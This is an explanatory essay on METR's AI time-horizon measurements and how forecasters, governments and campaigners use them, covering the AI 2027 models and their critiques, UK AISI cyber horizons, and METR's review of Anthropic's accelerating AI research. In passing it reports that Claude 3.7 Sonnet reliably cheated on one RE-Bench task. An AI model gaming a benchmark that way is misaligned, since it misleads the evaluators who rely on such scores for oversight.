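| Date if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one 10% less | August 2027 | April 2028 |

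METR's long-run trend does not reach either forecaster's required horizon by 2027. The early dates depend on the faster doubling time and on superexponential growth. Lifland required a horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic did, but with superexponential growth this delays the superhuman coder by only eight months.

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. They subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than the public ones METR had measured.

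Their largest adjustment was for AI's help with research. They measured the remaining distance in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and assumed that as AI improved, each calendar month would bring more than one month of that progress. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. He and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power, which they assumed would not speed up, so total progress would be about 4.75 times as fast. With Lifland's central values, all these adjustments together move the superexponential date from April 2028 to January 2027, and the exponential one from April 2031 to September 2028.

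Finally, they ran the simulation thousands of times, drawing most of the inputs at random from their ranges. In Lifland's results, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. His overall forecast was later, 2030, mostly because he expected factors outside the model to cause more delays than speed-ups.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the other method, called benchmarks and gaps. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, leaving out one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They forecast when AI would score about as well as the best human, and then estimated how much more progress it would need before it could do the real work of an AI company's engineers. Lifland's central estimates were:

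| What the AI still has to learn | Months at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 |
| Very large codebases | 3 |
| Vague goals, with no tests provided | 6 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 |
| The company's own specialized work | 1.7 |
| Working at 30 times the speed and a low cost | 6.9 |
| Anything else | 5.5 |

METR's time-horizon trend determines only the 18 months in the top row, out of a total of about 42. The time-horizon-extension method has to account for every difference between tests and real work by requiring a very long horizon, while the benchmarks-and-gaps method treats most of those differences separately. The second method is easier to interpret, but the forecasters had little data for most of the other rows. Lifland's median with benchmarks and gaps was December 2028. Three professional forecasters at the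 company FutureSearch used the same method and got a median of 2032.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model and its code. The AI Futures Project replied in detail several months later in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a 10% reduction each time, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. That date depends on neither the starting horizon nor the horizon a superhuman coder needs. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, Jurkovic's central values would give a superhuman coder only 15 months later.

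Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. He argued that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do, so an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be at a much earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If each took 5% less time, the horizon would become infinite in September 2032. If each took 15% less, that would happen in September 2027. The first version of the model treated the 10% reduction as certain, and Lifland added uncertainty about it in May 2025.

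The authors conceded that they had not thought through or explained their case for superexponential growth very well, and that one of their arguments for it was wrong. After more thought, though, they believed they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. Lifland also estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, without first checking what this implied for the curve. His estimates implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the 10% rule was too aggressive for short tasks, but he found no better formula that was equally simple.

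titotal also ran the model backward to see whether it would reproduce the past. It implied that AI had sped up research by a factor of less than one in earlier years, as if using no AI were faster than using none. This led the authors to a bug. Lifland had intended the extra speed from AI, the multiplier minus one, to grow exponentially. The code instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research was supposed to be 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast.

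Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. Combined with changes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved Lifland's median under time-horizon extension more than two years later, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%, which is still substantial. The project paid both critics $500. It described corrections of this size as normal in a young field and maintained that a flawed model was better than intuition alone.

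In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, titotal found that the simulation never used the curve the authors had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates instead. The authors replied that they had included these ranges in their write-up and explained why the ranges differed from the curve, but they agreed to make this clearer.

### The plotted curve and METR's measurements

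The AI 2027 website showed a curve extending METR's 80% time horizons. By March 2027, it reached tasks that take people years. titotal discovered that the timelines model had not produced the curve. Lifland had drawn a simplified one to match the events of the story, in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the one before. He had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time. The authors later found that the curve also had a bug, which made it rise too fast in 2025.

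AI 2027's forecasters had meanwhile used the curve to judge new results. After METR measured o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote the scenario, said the models had landed on "the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo said the results were consistent with superexponential growth, but that it was "way too early to call".

The authors apologized for the bug and agreed that they should have labeled the curve more clearly. They also pointed out that typical runs of the model rose more slowly in 2025 than the curve did, so the new results would have supported short timelines even more if compared with one of those runs. That is true of the speed of growth, but as the AI Futures Project acknowledged, the results gave little evidence about whether growth was superexponential.

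The plotted curve reached an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by then was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, almost three doublings lower. Lifland and Jurkovic's central doubling time would have given about an hour, so the forecast would have been too high even without the bug.

A reader could easily have missed this by comparing the curve, which uses 80% horizons, with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which seems to put AI ahead of schedule. Alexander had made a similar mistake in the spring, when he posted a graph of 50% horizons labeled as 80%. He corrected it after titotal pointed it out.

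The time horizon was only one of AI 2027's predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

### A new model with later dates

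At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the *AI Futures Model* and moved its main forecast to a milestone called Automated Coder. The milestone is reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model still relies on METR's trend, but it ties the time horizon to "effective compute" instead of the calendar. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the model, the horizon therefore grows more slowly if companies add chips or researchers more slowly, and faster if AI speeds up research.

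The AI 2027 forecasters now expected full coding automation three to five years later than their original model had predicted. Most of the change came from better modeling rather than new data. METR's disappointing 80% horizons accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years in the main comparison. Around two years came from expecting less help from AI before it could fully automate coding. Another two came from slower growth in computing power and staff, and from recognizing that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labor.

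Kokotajlo wrote that he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend, although he thought it was the best single source of evidence. He did not know whether the trend would stay exponential, or whether Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. He also worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks are so expensive to create and to time. When he assumed exponential growth and changed nothing else, his forecast for Automated Coder was delayed by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

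This sensitivity comes from the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which is the effective compute needed for one doubling of the time horizon divided by the effective compute needed for the previous doubling. A factor of 1 gives exponential growth. Lifland's median was 0.92, which means each doubling takes 8% less effective compute than the last.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the 80% horizon is 30 minutes at the end of 2025, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years, as Kokotajlo then believed. That is about 13.6 doublings away. If the factor is applied directly to the doubling time, the horizon reaches three working years in late 2029 with a factor of 0.92, in early 2032 with a factor of 1, and in mid-2036 with a factor of 1.08. The dates can be even further apart in the full model, because the authors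 expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was far too sensitive to METR's time horizons. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Kwa noted that changing the growth factor alone could move the forecast date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine this factor, and thought rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work could give a much narrower range of dates.

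Kwa's alternative has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa admired the larger model's detail and accepted that complexity can make a forecast more accurate. But a model with more parameters is harder to understand and more likely to fit noise in the data. Kwa's model forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032.

Kwa's simple model (METR, 2026) combines software engineering and "research taste" (judging which experiments are worth running) into one skill. Kwa therefore uses it to forecast when AI will automate research, but not how quickly superintelligence would follow.

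The two forecasts were fairly close. When Kwa published the note, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. But Kwa was forecasting the automation of 99% of AI research, which is a broader achievement than automating coding, so Kwa's forecast was, if anything, faster than Lifland's.

### From time horizons to measured speed-up

By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's data were a large part of the reason. The update switched to TH1.1, added new models including Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

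Some of that change came from METR's new tasks rather than from better AI. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He did not derive the new figure from a measurement. The forecasters also gave weight to evidence from outside METR, such as the annualized revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

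In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying on the time horizon alone. They wrote that this approach had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. Their preferred measure became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest form, they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, the wait until it reaches U is

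months = D · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where D is the number of months uplift minus one takes to double. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for Automated Coder. That is a wait of 21 months, until May 2028.

A twentyfold speed-up is easier to define than a ten-year time horizon, but nobody has measured the current speed-up well. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at a factor of about 4 on average, while METR's second trial with developers gave between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. If Kokotajlo's other estimates are unchanged, starting from 4 gives Automated Coder in autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. That range is still much narrower than the one Kwa found by changing the growth factor.

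The authors also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, using its past relationship with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for Automated Coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had estimated the inputs for all three himself.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their forecasts more abruptly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration, perhaps 80% of it due to AI. They calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes all of a company's human researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. By November, he and his co-authors all thought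 it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

The authors published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion. Their starting figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR had not measured that progress in time horizons, and it did not publish TH2 until ten days after the authors revised their forecast.

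## How governments, official reports and campaigners use the chart

The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park later set up the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI for policymakers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and nominees from more than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advise its writers. The report makes no policy recommendations. It has used METR's time horizons to show how quickly AI agents are improving, and on the whole it has reported the measure well.

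The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) correctly defined the 50% time horizon, including both human time and the success rate. It said that the tasks involved software engineering and reasoning, and that the best time horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. That is almost three doublings, or one about every four months. The report left out only one major qualification, METR's error range.

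They were also careful about other fields, writing that similar trends "may apply" there but that the evidence was weaker. However, they cited self-driving as a field improving at a similar rate. METR's July 2025 study had found a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, nearly three times as long as in software engineering.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) relies mainly on the 80% time horizon. It reports that AI has about an 80% success rate on well-specified software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes, and that the length of tasks AI can complete this reliably has been doubling every seven months. It projects that AI could do tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continues.

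Those dates follow from the trend. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. If the horizon doubled every seven months from then, it would be between two and seven hours during 2027 and reach about 80 hours, or ten working days, by the start of 2030. The forecast was cautious, because growth had been faster since 2024. If the horizon doubled every 4.2 months, it would reach 80 hours in spring 2028.

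Bengio and colleagues gave unusually thorough caveats. They warned that 80% success is probably too low for many professional settings if nobody supervises the AI, and that METR's tasks don't involve incomplete information or coordination between agents. They also cited a METR trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%.

They made two smaller mistakes. Their list of key developments says agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks, but it doesn't mention that this means failing one time in five, so readers who see only the list may think AI is more dependable than it is. A technical supplement makes AI look worse at long tasks than it is by saying that models with 50% success on tasks of two and a half hours fall below 25% at four hours. METR's average curve predicts about 40% at four hours, and 25% only at about nine.

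### The UK's time horizons for cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made its own time-horizon measurements. It wanted to know how quickly AI was getting better at cyberattacks so that the government could prepare.

AISI's first widely reported figure was a doubling every eight months. The institute wrote in the executive summary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that "performance in some areas" was doubling at that rate, without explaining what performance meant. Readers might have mistaken it for the success rate, which can double only once from 50%, because AISI also reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The technology news site DIGIT was clearer, writing that the duration of some cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling, although it didn't make clear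 that the duration is how long the tasks take people.

AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, explained the measurement much better. AISI copied METR's basic method, including the human task lengths and the error ranges found by resampling. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, for example by working out how a program functions without seeing its source code.

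These are the main differences from METR's January 2026 version:

| | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mostly software, including some cybersecurity | Cybersecurity only |
| Success rate it emphasizes | 50% | 80% |
| Task lengths based on timed people | About 60%, leaving out the shortest tasks | Over a third |
| Longest task | 30 hours | 12 hours |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 31 | 6 |
| Doubling time at 80% since late 2024 | 4.2 months, by AISI's calculation | 4.7 months |

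AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its example of how to interpret a result is more complete than most public statements about time horizons. It says that, with this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's tests.

The token limit makes models from different years easier to compare, but it hides some of what the newest ones can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Recent models also benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes growth look slower than it is.

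In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. At the first rate, the time horizon nearly triples in a year, and at the second it becomes almost six times as long. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it didn't depend on one unusually good result.

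Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of another acceleration. Its tests had also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

For harder tests, AISI uses two simulated company networks, too few to calculate a time horizon. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one in six of ten attempts and broke through the other in three of ten. Neither network had active defenders, and the model started with access to the system. AISI therefore does not treat its time horizons as a measure of how well AI would attack a defended company.

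Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, provides a partial check on the UK figures. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus used METR's method with ten professional security experts and found that time horizons on offensive cyber tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. The UK team also found that growth had sped up recently. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about three hours on the Lyptus tasks, with a limit of two million tokens, compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours for software.

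Some of these measures may also have a range of task lengths where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new time-horizon benchmark also publish plots showing how closely the time humans take on a task tracks its difficulty for AI. Without such plots, similar doubling times on two sets of tasks may not mean similar improvements in ability.

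### Shorter versions for business and policy readers

People outside AISI left out most of the qualifications on its doubling time when they used it to create urgency. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, called a government message to businesses an alarm bell. He said AI capabilities in cyber offence were doubling every four months according to AISI's assessment, twice the earlier pace.

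That is somewhat faster than AISI's 4.7 months, though the two newest models made a shorter doubling time plausible. The larger problem is that Patel referred to "capabilities" instead of how long tasks take humans, and didn't mention the success rate or the kind of test. A business leader could conclude that attacks will be twice as effective in four months. AISI's evidence supports its advice to invest in basic security soon, but a company can't use it to work out how much more likely a successful attack has become.

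Philip Fox's explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, keeps more of the detail. It draws four lessons for policy, the first of which is that AI progress is very fast. Fox shows both the 50% and 80% charts, gives the seven-month doubling time, and warns that the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is noisy. Fox also describes the chart as showing the "most complex" tasks AI can complete, although METR measures how long tasks take and some long tasks are simple. But the argument depends on the growth rate, which is the more dependable part of METR's results.

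### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR intends its work to inform oversight as well as public debate. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said its research would feed directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. It also partners with AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for the speed of AI progress. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. AI, rather than faster growth in computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration. The threshold does not mention a time horizon.

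METR had already criticized how Anthropic assessed this risk. In May, it reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case (METR, 2026). It considered a staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The full review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, noted that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see.

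In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

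METR published a broader assessment alongside that review on 5 November. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, but it did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

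Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Basis for the estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
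| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at the old rate. The unreleased models don't fit that explanation well.

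METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That included its reasons for thinking AI was the main cause and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check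 but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

The estimate quickly became part of the argument about slowing AI development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks and was highly uncertain. Mowshowitz, who wants AI development to slow down, included the range from 1.3 to 3 but called it a confidence interval, though METR had offered it as a judgment. He also backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. The redactions are a good reason for that request, since lawmakers would otherwise have to act on a conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it.

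### Whether a rate makes a better threshold

A threshold based on the rate of progress avoids some of the worst problems with time horizons. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Suppose a company promised extra precautions once its models reached a one-month time horizon. If the horizon doubled every four months, this error could make the company act nearly five months too early or too late, but it would barely change the doubling time. With a threshold based on the rate, the company also wouldn't need to know which time horizon would let AI automate research.

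But a rate takes time to measure. Suppose the time horizon had been doubling every four months and began doubling every two. Three months later, it would be only 1.7 times as long as on the old path, a small difference when the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. After a year it would be eight times as long and the change would be obvious, but the company's models would already have been improving at the faster rate for a year.

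Anthropic's policy partly avoids this delay because an expected acceleration also counts. In early November, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. This lets a company act early, but it makes the threshold depend on the company's own forecast.

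The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so the acceleration might be less than 1.9 times when compared with its best earlier period. METR's main interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the public measurement can't establish whether the acceleration is above or below two times.

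Any rate also depends on the scale used to measure progress. On METR's chart, growth can appear to speed up while models cross the flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, even if their ability is rising steadily. Anthropic's index has a similar weakness. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

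Finally, the rate of progress does not measure how capable a model is. A leading company could improve steadily until its models were dangerous without ever crossing a rate threshold, and a company far behind its rivals could double its pace without building anything dangerous. A safety policy therefore needs direct tests of what models can do as well as a limit on acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks METR's findings also make it more urgent for regulators to define AI-driven self-improvement. Measuring the rate more precisely would not provide that definition, because faster progress can also come from better ideas, more staff or more computing power.
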